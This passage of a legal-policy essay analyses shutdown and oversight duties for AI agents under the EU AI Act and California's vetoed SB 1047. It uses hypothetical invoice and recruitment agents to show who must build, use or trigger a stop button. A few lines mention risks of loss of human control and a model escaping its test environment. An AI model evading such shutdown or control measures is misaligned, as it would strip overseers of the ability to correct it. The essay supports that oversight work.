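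In the invoice example, Developer A is therefore the provider of the model, Firm B is the provider of the system and Firm D is the deployer. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, another law firm's guide, points out that offering access through an API counts as putting a model on the market, so Developer A is a provider even though the weights never leave its servers. If Firm D had hired a contractor to build the agent and then put it into service under its own name, Firm D would be both provider and deployer.

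American and Chinese companies have the same duties as European ones if they place their models or systems on the EU market, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended law.

If Cloud C only rents Firm D a server, it has no role under the Act and so no standing duty to be able to halt an agent on that server.

### From invoices to job applications

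An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product covered by Annex I of the Act, such as a medical device, or helps keep such a product safe. It is also high-risk if its purpose falls within one of the eight sensitive areas in Annex III, which include education, employment, credit and law enforcement. Neither annex covers paying suppliers. In their table of common agents, Nannini and colleagues note that an accounting agent would become high-risk if it judged people's creditworthiness, and they class recruitment agents as high-risk.

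Suppose Firm B also sells a recruitment agent, built on the same model from Developer A and much the same harness. It reads applications, ranks candidates, books interviews and emails rejections. Firm D uses it to hire upholsterers. After an update, the agent starts rejecting everyone with a recent gap in employment, including women returning from maternity leave.

The two agents are nearly identical as software, but the Act doesn't require Firm B to build a stop button for the invoice agent or Firm D to use one. For the recruitment agent, Firm B must make it possible to stop the agent, and Firm D must suspend it once the firm has reason to think the agent endangers applicants' rights.

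Many agents are harder to classify. *Regulating AI Agents*, by Kathrin Gardhouse, Amin Oueslati and Noam Kolt, cites a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent. The study is from March 2023, before legislators had settled the Act's final wording, so the share may be lower now. General-purpose office agents are the hardest to classify, because the same product can summarise meetings and rank job applicants. Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 would treat such a system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the other materials suggested that customers could use the product for hiring.

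### The stop button

Article 14 requires Firm B to design the recruitment agent so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Firm B can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for Firm D to carry out, or do both. The people overseeing the agent must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state (as reproduced in RGPD's *Article 14*).

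Firm B can put this button in its own harness without Developer A's help. It is sensible to put it there because the harness can distinguish Firm D's recruitment agent from every other agent on the same model.

Providers must meet the article's requirements only "as appropriate and proportionate". The article doesn't set a time limit for halting the agent, define a safe state or mention sub-agents. For the recruitment agent, a safe halt would presumably hold any unsent rejections and leave a list of the candidates already rejected. If the button ended the agent's loop but the email service still delivered 200 queued rejections, Firm B could hardly claim that the agent had halted safely.

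Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that such a button can work for agents. They argue that someone must specify in advance what will trigger a kill switch, which is often impossible for an agent in a new situation. They also argue that a rollback requires a safe state to return to, and point out that agents may act too fast for people to follow.

The argument about triggers applies to automatic shutdowns. Article 14 gives the decision to a person, who can press a button when something looks strange, even if they hadn't predicted it. Speed is a more serious problem, because the agent may have sent hundreds of rejections before a recruiter reads one. But Article 14 requires effective oversight, and a button that nobody could press in time would not provide it. Firm B could meet the requirement by having the agent hold each rejection until a recruiter approves it.

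European standards bodies are writing standards that fill in the Act's details, and they aimed to finish them by the end of 2026. Nannini and colleagues describe one on logging, transparency and human oversight, which was still a confidential working draft early that year. Once the EU has adopted a standard, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. The oversight standard will therefore probably affect how stop buttons are designed more than the one sentence about them in Article 14.

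### What the deployer must do

Under *Article 26*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, Firm D, as the deployer, must use the agent in line with Firm B's instructions and monitor how it operates. It must keep any of the agent's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, support and authority. If a recruiter could see that the agent was rejecting good candidates but needed a director's permission to halt it, Firm D would probably not have met the oversight requirement.

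Article 26 also contains the Act's clearest shutdown duty. If Firm D has reason to consider that the agent, used as instructed, may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend the agent's use. It must also, without undue delay, inform either Firm B or the distributor, as well as the national market surveillance authority, the public body that polices product safety. The duty applies even without proof of harm or an order from an official. Discrimination against mothers affects a fundamental right, so a credible suspicion about the rejections would be enough to trigger the duty.

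If Firm D identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell Firm B, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. This order makes sense for an agent because Firm B can check whether its other customers have the same problem.

The duty to suspend doesn't cover every costly mistake. If the recruitment agent merely paid candidates too much for their train tickets, Firm D would lose money, but nobody's health, safety or rights would be at risk.

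### Must deployers carry out the provider's oversight measures?

Gardhouse and colleagues find a gap between Articles 14 and 26. Firm B must design the agent for oversight and may leave some of the measures to Firm D, but in their reading Firm D doesn't have to put those measures in place. They argue that Firm D's general duty to follow instructions does not clearly cover complex oversight mechanisms, and they describe its monitoring duty as passive observation, with suspension when a risk arises. If they are right, Firm D could lawfully ignore an instruction from Firm B to have a recruiter on call with access to the stop button.

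The articles themselves support the opposite reading. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the human oversight measures, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow those instructions. Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", in the European Commission's text. This wording implies that the deployer will implement the measures and may decide how. Firm D could choose which recruiter is on call, but it would have to have one.

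Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt are right that no sentence in Article 26 plainly orders deployers to implement the measures. A deployer facing a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover would raise this point. The Commission could settle the question in the guidelines on Article 26 that the amended Act requires it to issue.

A more serious weakness is that Firm D's duties depend on the quality of Firm B's instructions. If Firm B asks only for a trained person to supervise the agent, Firm D can comply by naming one. Article 26 does not separately require Firm D to list the agent's credentials, find its sub-agents or rehearse a stop.

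### When the builder must correct, disable or recall an agent

If Firm B has reason to think that its recruitment agent doesn't comply with the Act, Article 20 requires it to immediately bring the agent into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. Firm B must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the agent also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, Firm B must investigate the cause and notify the authorities.

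The Act distinguishes withdrawal, which keeps a system from reaching new customers, from recall, which means returning the copies deployers already have to the provider, taking them out of service or disabling them. Firm B would withdraw the agent by closing its sales page, which would not affect Firm D. To recall it, Firm B would have to get existing customers' agents switched off.

How Firm B could do this depends on where the agents run. If Firm B hosts them, it can disable them all itself. If they run on customers' own servers and the software has no remote switch, Firm B has to tell each customer to stop them and rely on someone reading the message. Article 20 doesn't expressly require a remote switch. The stop button in Article 14 is for the people who oversee the agent, usually the deployer's staff.

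The duties of builder and deployer complement each other when a fault affects many customers, because a deployer can report the fault and the builder can reach everyone affected. A recruiter at Firm D notices the rejections on Monday, and Firm D suspends the agent and informs Firm B. Firm B traces the fault to its latest update, disables the agent for its other customers, who haven't noticed anything yet, and sends out a correction.

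The two duties can also apply at different times. Firm B must act on any breach of the high-risk requirements, even if nobody is in danger. For example, if it finds that the agent has stopped keeping proper logs, it must correct this, though Firm D may have no reason to suspend the agent.

Cloud C could have a similar duty if it sells the agent through its marketplace, because it would then probably be a distributor. A distributor that has reason to think a high-risk system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw or recall it, or make sure the provider does.

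If the companies do nothing, the market surveillance authority can order them to correct, withdraw or recall the system by a deadline it sets, which can be no more than 15 working days away. Gardhouse and colleagues add that in some circumstances authorities can ask online service providers or other third parties to restrict access to the API through which people use an AI system. A company such as Cloud C might therefore have to help with a stop even though it has no duty to prepare for one. These powers are useful against a builder that refuses to fix its product, but they are too slow for an agent that is already sending rejections.

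### How a company becomes the provider

According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that has built nothing can take on the provider's duties by putting a new brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifying it, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The text in RGPD's *Article 25* lets a company that only changes the brand agree by contract that someone else will perform those duties.

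A change of purpose is the easiest to make by accident. The invoice agent already reads documents and sends emails, so a manager at Firm D might rewrite its instructions and give it a folder of job applications. Firm D would then be the provider of a high-risk system, though a furniture maker is unlikely to know this or the duties that follow. It would need technical documentation, a risk management system, an assessment that the agent complies with the Act, and a way to stop the agent safely.

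Firm B, meanwhile, ceases to be the provider of that particular system. Under the 2026 amendments it must cooperate closely with Firm D. The European Parliament and Council specify that, where relevant, this includes:

- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance
- information about the system's known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

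Firm B owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system. Most builders will presumably add a sentence saying so to their terms, but it is uncertain whether that is enough. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a bare disclaimer would not be a reason to classify a system as low-risk, but that is a different question from whether it releases Firm B from these duties.

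The list also does not include stopping the agent. Firm B can still cut the repurposed agent off from the model, because it holds the key to its account with Developer A. But when Firm D became the provider, it took over Firm B's duty under Article 20 to correct or disable a faulty high-risk system.

If Firm B itself sells a high-risk agent, the Act also requires it to have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model, tool or service for the agent. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that Firm B needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 wording expressly includes AI models, so Firm B needs such an agreement with Developer A. The agreement could name an emergency contact and commit Developer A to disabling a key within an hour of a request, though the Act doesn't require those terms.

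This rule exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools and components other than general-purpose AI models. A developer that publishes its model's weights could hardly make a written agreement with every company that downloads them, unless the licence counts as one.

The amendments also made breaches of these cooperation duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. For small and medium-sized companies, and now also for slightly larger "small mid-caps", the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

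### Duties of the model developer

Article 53 sets the basic duties for developers of general-purpose AI models. Developer A must keep technical documentation, give companies such as Firm B the information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which are models whose capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes systemic risk if a model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. The Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in a designation. The developer of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

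None of these duties requires Developer A to be able to cut off an agent. The developer might need that ability to reduce a particular risk, but the articles don't specify how to reduce it.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how developers can comply with the Act. Independent experts led its drafting over nine months, with input from more than a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, 24 developers have signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also test each model as part of a larger system with tools, which shows much more about how it would behave as an agent than asking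 it single questions.

Gardhouse and colleagues found that the Code contains no specific measures for controlling agents, such as "emergency stops at the model level". The Code lists broad types of safeguard, including access controls, staged release, ways of identifying agents and tools for monitoring incidents. Developers choose the ones they consider appropriate and justify their choice. No signatory has to show that it can cut off a single dangerous agent, or do so within a set time.

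That finding is correct, but it understates how close the Code comes to a shutdown duty. Signatories must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, both before release and while the model is in use. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably will be, signatories must restrict the model or keep it off the market until they have added safeguards and repeated the assessment. A developer can do this for a model on its own servers only if it has a way to limit access. The Code therefore implies a switch for the whole model but doesn't describe one, and it has nothing comparable for a single agent.

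The Code's legal force is also modest. The European Parliament and Council state in the preamble to the 2026 amendments that following a code of practice doesn't create a presumption of compliance, although Gardhouse and colleagues write that following this one does. Developers can still rely on a code to show that they comply if the Commission has judged it adequate.

### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

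Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a fine-tuner becomes a model provider once the fine-tuning uses one third of the computation used to train the original model. If the fine-tuner can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is one third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 for any other. The new provider's documentation duties cover only its modification.

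By a rough estimate, Firm B would be far below the threshold. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If Developer A's model has 100 billion parameters and each of Firm B's 5,000 past invoices comes to 20,000 tokens, one pass through the invoices takes about 6 × 10^19 operations. If Developer A used 10^25 operations to train the model, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24, some 55,000 times as much. Developer A therefore remains the only provider of the model, even though Firm B has changed how the model treats invoices.

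No such threshold applies to systems, so Firm D could become the provider of a high-risk agent by rewriting a paragraph of instructions, without training anything.

### The Commission's power to withdraw a model

*Article 93* allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict the supply of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may also request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level. Before the Commission makes a request, its AI Office, which supervises these models, may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers during those talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

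A developer that doesn't comply with such a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble describes these requests as a way to enforce the developer's obligations (reproduced in Springlex, 2024).

Article 93 resembles the American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, but the Commission's power comes from a law about AI and applies to the EU market. A provider could therefore comply by blocking customers in the EU, without checking anyone's nationality. A request to restrict supply could also be narrower than a full withdrawal. However, Article 93 sets no timetable, and the provider can challenge the decision in court. Even if the Commission requests a recall, weights that have already been published cannot be retrieved.

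If the model helped people make weapons, that could justify withdrawing it across the EU. For Firm B's faulty update, the Act provides narrower remedies in Articles 20 and 26.

The authorities must also work out which of them is responsible. National authorities generally supervise agents, and the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The 2026 amendments make the AI Office solely responsible for supervising an agent if the same company, or companies in the same group, made both the agent and its model, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement. If Developer A built its own recruitment agent, the AI Office would supervise it, while a national authority would supervise Firm B's.

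The AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority over the agents in its charge, including the power to order their withdrawal or recall. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily income or turnover until the company obeys. But if a national authority suspects that one of these agents breaks the rules and asks the AI Office to act, the office may take up to four months to say whether it will. It is also small for its range of tasks. Gardhouse and colleagues report that it had 125 staff in late 2025, including economists, lawyers and people who work on promoting AI.

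### A more hopeful reading

Nannini and colleagues are more optimistic that the Act can deal with agents. They think legislators deliberately left "agent" undefined so that the rules would still apply as technology changed. An agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system, and in their view the rules already address its particular risks in principle, but companies lack a method for applying them. Nannini and colleagues propose twelve steps, based on a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

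Such an inventory would also make an agent easier to stop, because Firm D can't revoke a credential or close a connection it has forgotten. They also recommend using ordinary software outside the model to enforce the limits on the agent's access.

They conclude, however, that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. The recruitment agent might, for example, store notes on which candidates the managers liked and gradually change its rankings to match. If Firm B can't reconstruct how the rankings changed, it can't show that the agent still does what the original assessment covered.

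Both papers recognise that the Act suits stable products better than changing agents, but they draw different conclusions. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that people lose protection because the rules don't fit. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent that doesn't fit the rules cannot lawfully be on the market, which is a stricter safeguard than any stop button. The Act's text supports Nannini and colleagues, since providers must meet the high-risk requirements before selling a system. Gardhouse and colleagues are probably closer to what will happen in practice, because most providers assess their own compliance and no official has to approve an agent before it goes on sale.

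### What applies now and what starts later

The EU postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities in time. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* stresses that the delay did not suspend the bans on certain practices or the duties for general-purpose models.

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
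| Duties for new general-purpose AI models (Articles 53 and 55) | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties (including Article 93) | 2 August 2026 |
| Most duties to tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for models that were on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk duties for sensitive uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
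| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Articles 14, 20, 25 and 26 are all in the postponed part of the Act. So at the end of 2026, the Act doesn't yet require Firm B to put a stop button in its recruitment agent, or Firm D to suspend the agent if it discriminates.

If a high-risk system was on the market before December 2027, the Act will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that the exemption depends on when the first unit of a type and model went on sale, so later units of the same design are exempt too. Firm B could launch its recruitment agent in November 2027 and go on selling it without a stop button. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

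This exemption suits machines that stay the same for years. Agents change more often, as builders rewrite their instructions, add tools and replace models. Replacing the model can alter an agent's behaviour more than any other single change, so it should count as a significant change of design, but the amendments don't settle whether it does. If authorities decide it doesn't, some agents could keep their exemption indefinitely.

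### Agents that are not high-risk

The European Commission states that the Act imposes no obligations on AI systems with minimal risk. When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that 85 per cent of AI systems would face no requirements. Companies had not yet begun to use agents based on language models, so the figure is a poor guide to how many agents are exempt.

The Act imposes at most a transparency duty for the invoice agent. Because the agent writes to suppliers, Firm B may have to make sure they know they are dealing with an AI system. This could help a supplier make sense of an odd message, but it doesn't give anyone a way to stop the payments. Developer A's duties for the model still apply, but a few thousand euros paid to a fraudster are not a systemic risk.

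Other EU laws cover parts of the problem. Nannini and colleagues list the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as relevant to accounting agents, because invoices contain information about employees and suppliers. Data protection authorities can order a company to stop processing personal data, which in practice can stop an AI system. In March 2023 the Italian authority did this to OpenAI, which then blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. But the authority was concerned about personal data and protecting children, and would have had no comparable reason to intervene over a wrong bank account number. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, may also give Firm B a financial reason to build a good stop button.

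Firm D needs no legal duty to stop the false payments, because it is losing its own money. A deployer has less incentive to act when its agent harms outsiders. A sales agent that pesters strangers or a coding agent that damages another company's server may also fall outside the high-risk categories. The deployer of such an agent could be slow to notice the harm and, if the agent is otherwise profitable, reluctant to switch it off.

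## SB 1047's shutdown duty for developers

The EU puts its stopping duties on agent builders and deployers and gives model developers none. California's legislators tried the reverse in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down. Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the bill in February, and the advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored it. The state Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, and the Senate approved the final text the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill is still the most detailed attempt to put a shutdown duty on model developers.

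### Who counted as a developer

The duty applied to developers of covered models, which were those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Only computing power counted towards the cost, at average cloud prices when training began. In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that a covered model would need roughly ten times as much computing power as any existing model.

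Because of the dollar condition, the bill would have covered fewer models as computing became cheaper. Zvi Mowshowitz objected to this in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* when legislators added the condition in June. He cited rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, or $110 million on older chips. At $70 million, a developer could exceed the operations threshold by about 40 per cent before its costs reached $100 million and the bill's duties applied.

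A company that fine-tuned a covered model became a developer only if the fine-tuning passed both of the bill's thresholds, 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide from the bill's supporters, explains that anyone who spent less had no obligations. The computing power for Firm B's fine-tuning on 5,000 invoices would have cost less than $100 at 2024 prices.

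The Assembly committee doubted that this threshold was in the right place. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, but judging by OpenAI's guidance, fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens starts to change a model's behaviour. A customer could therefore alter a model with a tiny fraction of the original computing power, and the original developer would still be responsible for its safety. This is a serious problem for a duty to make derivatives safe, but it matters less for a shutdown duty, because Developer A can switch off a fine-tuned model on its own servers without understanding how fine-tuning changed it.

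### What the developer had to do

Before training began, the developer had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". In its enrolled text the California Legislature defined a full shutdown as the end of three activities:

- the training of a covered model
- the operation of a covered model that a developer controls
- the operation of all derivatives that a developer controls

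The duty covered even models that no customer used, such as a research version that Developer A's own staff ran as an agent. The bill didn't define "promptly" or prescribe a shutdown method. Developer A could presumably have complied by having a tested procedure for ending its training jobs and disabling every model on its servers.

A full shutdown meant stopping all three activities, so a developer that could only switch everything off at once would have met the definition. Another clause mentioned shutting down "particular covered model derivatives", which suggests that legislators also considered narrower shutdowns. But the bill didn't require developers to be able to cut off a single customer or agent.

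The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that described in detail the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown. The developer chose those conditions. It had to publish the protocol with any necessary redactions and give the state's Attorney General the full text on request. It also had to review the protocol every year and make senior staff responsible for following it as written.

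The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but the duty to do so would have come mainly from each developer's own safety protocol. If a developer had promised to shut down any model that broke out of its test environment, it would have broken the law by leaving such a model running. If it had promised only to act in "extreme circumstances", the Attorney General could have complained that the protocol wasn't detailed enough, but would have found it hard to prove that a particular situation required a shutdown.

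A separate rule could also have forced a stop by barring developers from using a covered model, or making it available, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill's examples included weapons that cause mass casualties, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The example closest to agents was harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Firm D's agent would have had to pay well over 100,000 false invoices of €3,200 each to do $500 million in damage.

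SB 1047 would have required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, such as a power grid or a hospital network. The developer could still have gone ahead despite that risk. But a developer can rarely see what depends on an agent, so it could have weighed the risk properly only by asking its customers in advance, and the bill didn't require them to provide that information.

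Only the Attorney General could have sued under the bill. A court could have ordered a developer to install a missing switch even if no one had been hurt. Fines would have required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For even the cheapest covered model, the first fine could have been about $10 million, compared with $50,000 for a cluster operator. Developer A could not have passed this liability on to Firm B in its terms of service, because the bill would have made such terms void.

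### How "controlled by a developer" entered the bill

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of SB 1047. The definition of a full shutdown changed more than once, and each change reduced the number of copies a developer had to be able to stop.

| Version in 2024 | Copies that a full shutdown had to stop |
|---|---|
| 8 April | All copies and derivatives on computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person" |
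| 5 June | Those on computers held by the original developer or a cluster operator, with an exception for some licences |
| 18 June, committee amendments | The covered model, and derivatives "controlled by a developer" |
| Final text | The covered model and its derivatives, in both cases only if a developer controls them |

In the California Legislature's April draft, "a person" could be any individual or company, so the draft, read literally, would have required a developer that published its weights to be able to stop a copy on a stranger's laptop. A derivative could be any modified copy, however much training someone else had added. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) objected that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they couldn't control. Opponents feared that companies such as Meta would stop publishing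 their models to avoid the liability, leaving start-ups without models to build on, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*.

The California Legislature's June draft met only part of the objection. It still covered copies on a cluster operator's machines, even if a customer had put them there. It exempted models whose licences were neither granted at the licensor's discretion nor separately negotiated, which presumably meant open-weight models released under standard licences. CalChamber called the exceptions hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient".

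The same draft introduced a rule that a model stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 per cent of the computing power used to train the original. The committee soon replaced the percentage with a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the two limits are close. For a model trained with ten times as many, the fixed limit is only 3 per cent of the original computation, so responsibility would pass to the fine-tuner much sooner.

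The committee rewrote the shutdown definition to let developers put the switch in the hardware that trains or runs a model, instead of in the model itself, and to exclude derivatives outside the developer's control. Its analysis assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". But the amendment applied the words "controlled by a developer" only to derivatives. Legislators applied them to the covered model as well before the final vote.

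Some of the bill's critics missed the change. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), published on 19 August, quotes an already outdated objection that the shutdown control would have to halt "the model and all derivative models", including downloaded ones.

In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a letter to two investment firms that opposed the bill, Wiener (2024) called the phrase "kill switch" misleading. He wrote that he had always intended the duty to cover only models within the developer's control, and that the amendment merely made this "crystal clear". Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, had read the earlier drafts the same way. Wiener may have intended this limit, but the April wording didn't express it, so the critics had good reason to ask for the change.

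The limit made the duty possible to perform, but Mowshowitz pointed out that it did so by excusing the developers of published models, which are the hardest to stop.

The final text did not define "controlled", so it was unclear whether the shutdown duty covered models sold through cloud marketplaces, where a developer has to ask the operator to cut off a model. If control includes a contractual right to make that request, SB 1047 would have required a developer to have a fast procedure with every operator that sold its model. If control means holding the weights on the developer's own machines, the duty would not have covered the marketplace copies. Wiener's letter doesn't settle this, because he used the developer's "control" and "possession" interchangeably.

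### Four cases

Suppose that SB 1047 has become law and Developer A's model is a covered model. Firm D wants to run an agent on it. The cases differ in how much the model is fine-tuned, if at all, and where.

| Case | Who must be able to shut the model down |
|---|---|
| Firm B's agent uses the model through Developer A's API | Developer A |
| Firm B fine-tunes the model for $1 million, and it stays on Developer A's servers | Almost certainly Developer A |
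| Firm B fine-tunes the model for $1 million, and it runs on Firm D's machines | Nobody |
| Another company, Firm E, fine-tunes the model for $20 million and runs it itself | Firm E, if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations; otherwise nobody |

In the API case, Developer A controls the model and must be able to shut it down for everyone. Firm B built the agent but hasn't trained a model, so it isn't a developer. If the agent starts paying false invoices, the bill doesn't require Developer A to act. Developer A also complies even if its only switch would cut off thousands of properly working agents along with Firm D's.

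The $1 million fine-tune on Developer A's servers should give the same result, since Firm B has spent a tenth of the amount that would make it a developer. But in what looks like a drafting mistake, the final text counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, reads the clause that way. Cheaper fine-tunes, which are by far the most common, would then not be fine-tuned derivatives, and a full shutdown might not have to include them.

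Developer A would be unwise to rely on this. A copy combined with other software is also a derivative, whatever it cost, and Firm B has combined the model with its own program. If Firm B trained only an adapter, the agent still runs on the original model, and shutting down that model stops the agent. The committee's June version had no dollar figure in this clause, and the supporters' summary describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. A court would probably have read the clause with that purpose in mind.

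No one has the duty if the same fine-tuned model runs on Firm D's machines. Suppose Developer A publishes the weights, Firm B downloads and fine-tunes them, and Firm D runs the result in its office. Developer A no longer controls the copy, Firm B has spent too little to count as a developer, and Firm D has only used the model. Even if Firm D rented a machine from Cloud C, no one would have the duty, because one machine is almost certainly too small for the bill's cluster rule.

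Before publishing the weights, Developer A would still have had to test whether others could modify the model to make it dangerous, and it could not have released the model if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. For open weights, then, the bill regulated the decision to publish and did not require a recall afterward. This approach works only if the developer's tests find the danger before release.

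The duty would also not have covered copies of a model on a closed government network if the developer had no control over them, as with Anthropic's models at the Pentagon. Where the bill's requirements for developers strictly conflicted with the terms of a contract with a federal agency, the contract would have prevailed.

In the last case, Firm E's $20 million is twice the spending threshold for a developer, but Firm E must also meet the operations threshold. At Clark's lower estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $20 million buys about 2.9 × 10^25, just under that threshold. Firm E would then have no duties, and neither would Developer A, because the model runs on Firm E's machines. If prices fell by half, the same money would buy about 5.7 × 10^25 operations, and Firm E would become the developer of a new covered model. Before fine-tuning began, Firm E would need its own shutdown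 capability and a protocol stating when it would use that capability.

Firm D owes nothing in these cases. According to the supporters' summary, the bill imposed obligations only on developers and operators of computing clusters, apart from a rule that stopped developers' contractors from retaliating against whistleblowers. An ordinary deployer didn't need a stop button, a trained supervisor or a list of its agent's credentials. It didn't have to suspend an agent it knew was causing harm, or tell the developer about the harm. That omission is defensible in a law about catastrophes, because few deployers could cause one by accident. But it means the bill would have done almost nothing about ordinary agent failures, which the deployer is usually the first to notice and the best placed to stop.

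### Objections to the shutdown clause

CalChamber argued that the bill ignored the AI value chain, the series of companies between a model and its users. It said liability should rest with the user who intends harm, because a developer can't foresee or block every misuse. Wiener replied that anyone harmed by a developer could already sue for negligence, and that his bill added only a narrow right for the Attorney General to sue.

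His answer deals with liability in general. The better defence of the shutdown clause is that it required a developer to be able to turn off machines and models under its own control. No user can do that for the developer, and it doesn't require foreseeing what customers might do. The value-chain objection is stronger against what the bill left out. Besides requiring the developer to be able to shut down the whole model, the bill could have given the deployer a duty to stop its own agent.

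At the committee's hearing on 18 June, CalChamber's Ronak Daylami said that the amended shutdown requirement still had no limiting principle (transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024). In her view the bill was not based on risk, because a shutdown could include harmless products built on the same model. Nobody at the hearing answered this point directly. Wiener replied in general terms that he had chosen a "light touch" and had refused requests for government licences and for liability without fault.

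Daylami was right about how broad the switch was. A full shutdown by Developer A would stop both a weather service and a weapons project. But the bill left it to developers to say when they would use the switch, and they had strong commercial reasons to reserve it for emergencies. Legislators could have met her objection by also requiring a narrower switch, so that a developer wouldn't have to choose between cutting off everyone and doing nothing.

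The founder of a San Diego weather-forecasting company told the committee that small firms could not build on a large model if it might be shut down because some people misused it. Wiener answered that the bill covered only the largest developers, but that doesn't help a small company that relies on one of them. The clause on critical infrastructure might have protected a power company, but probably not the forecaster or the farmers who were its customers. The bill also gave customers no right to notice or compensation.

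Still, customers can lose a model even without a state shutdown law, as Fable 5's users found. With a published protocol, the forecaster would at least have known roughly when to expect a shutdown and could have arranged a second supplier.

CalChamber also listed full shutdown among the bill's "impossible pre-training requirements". This is its weakest objection, because a company about to spend $100 million on computing power can make sure it can stop the training run. Developers could not have shut down copies that other people had downloaded, but the committee had excluded those from the requirement by the time Daylami spoke.

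The open-source objection persisted into August. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Wiener told Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, that she had described the provision inaccurately. He wrote that a developer would no longer be responsible for shutting down a model after releasing it as open source.

### What the veto message criticised

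The governor objected mainly to which models the bill covered. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. The bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

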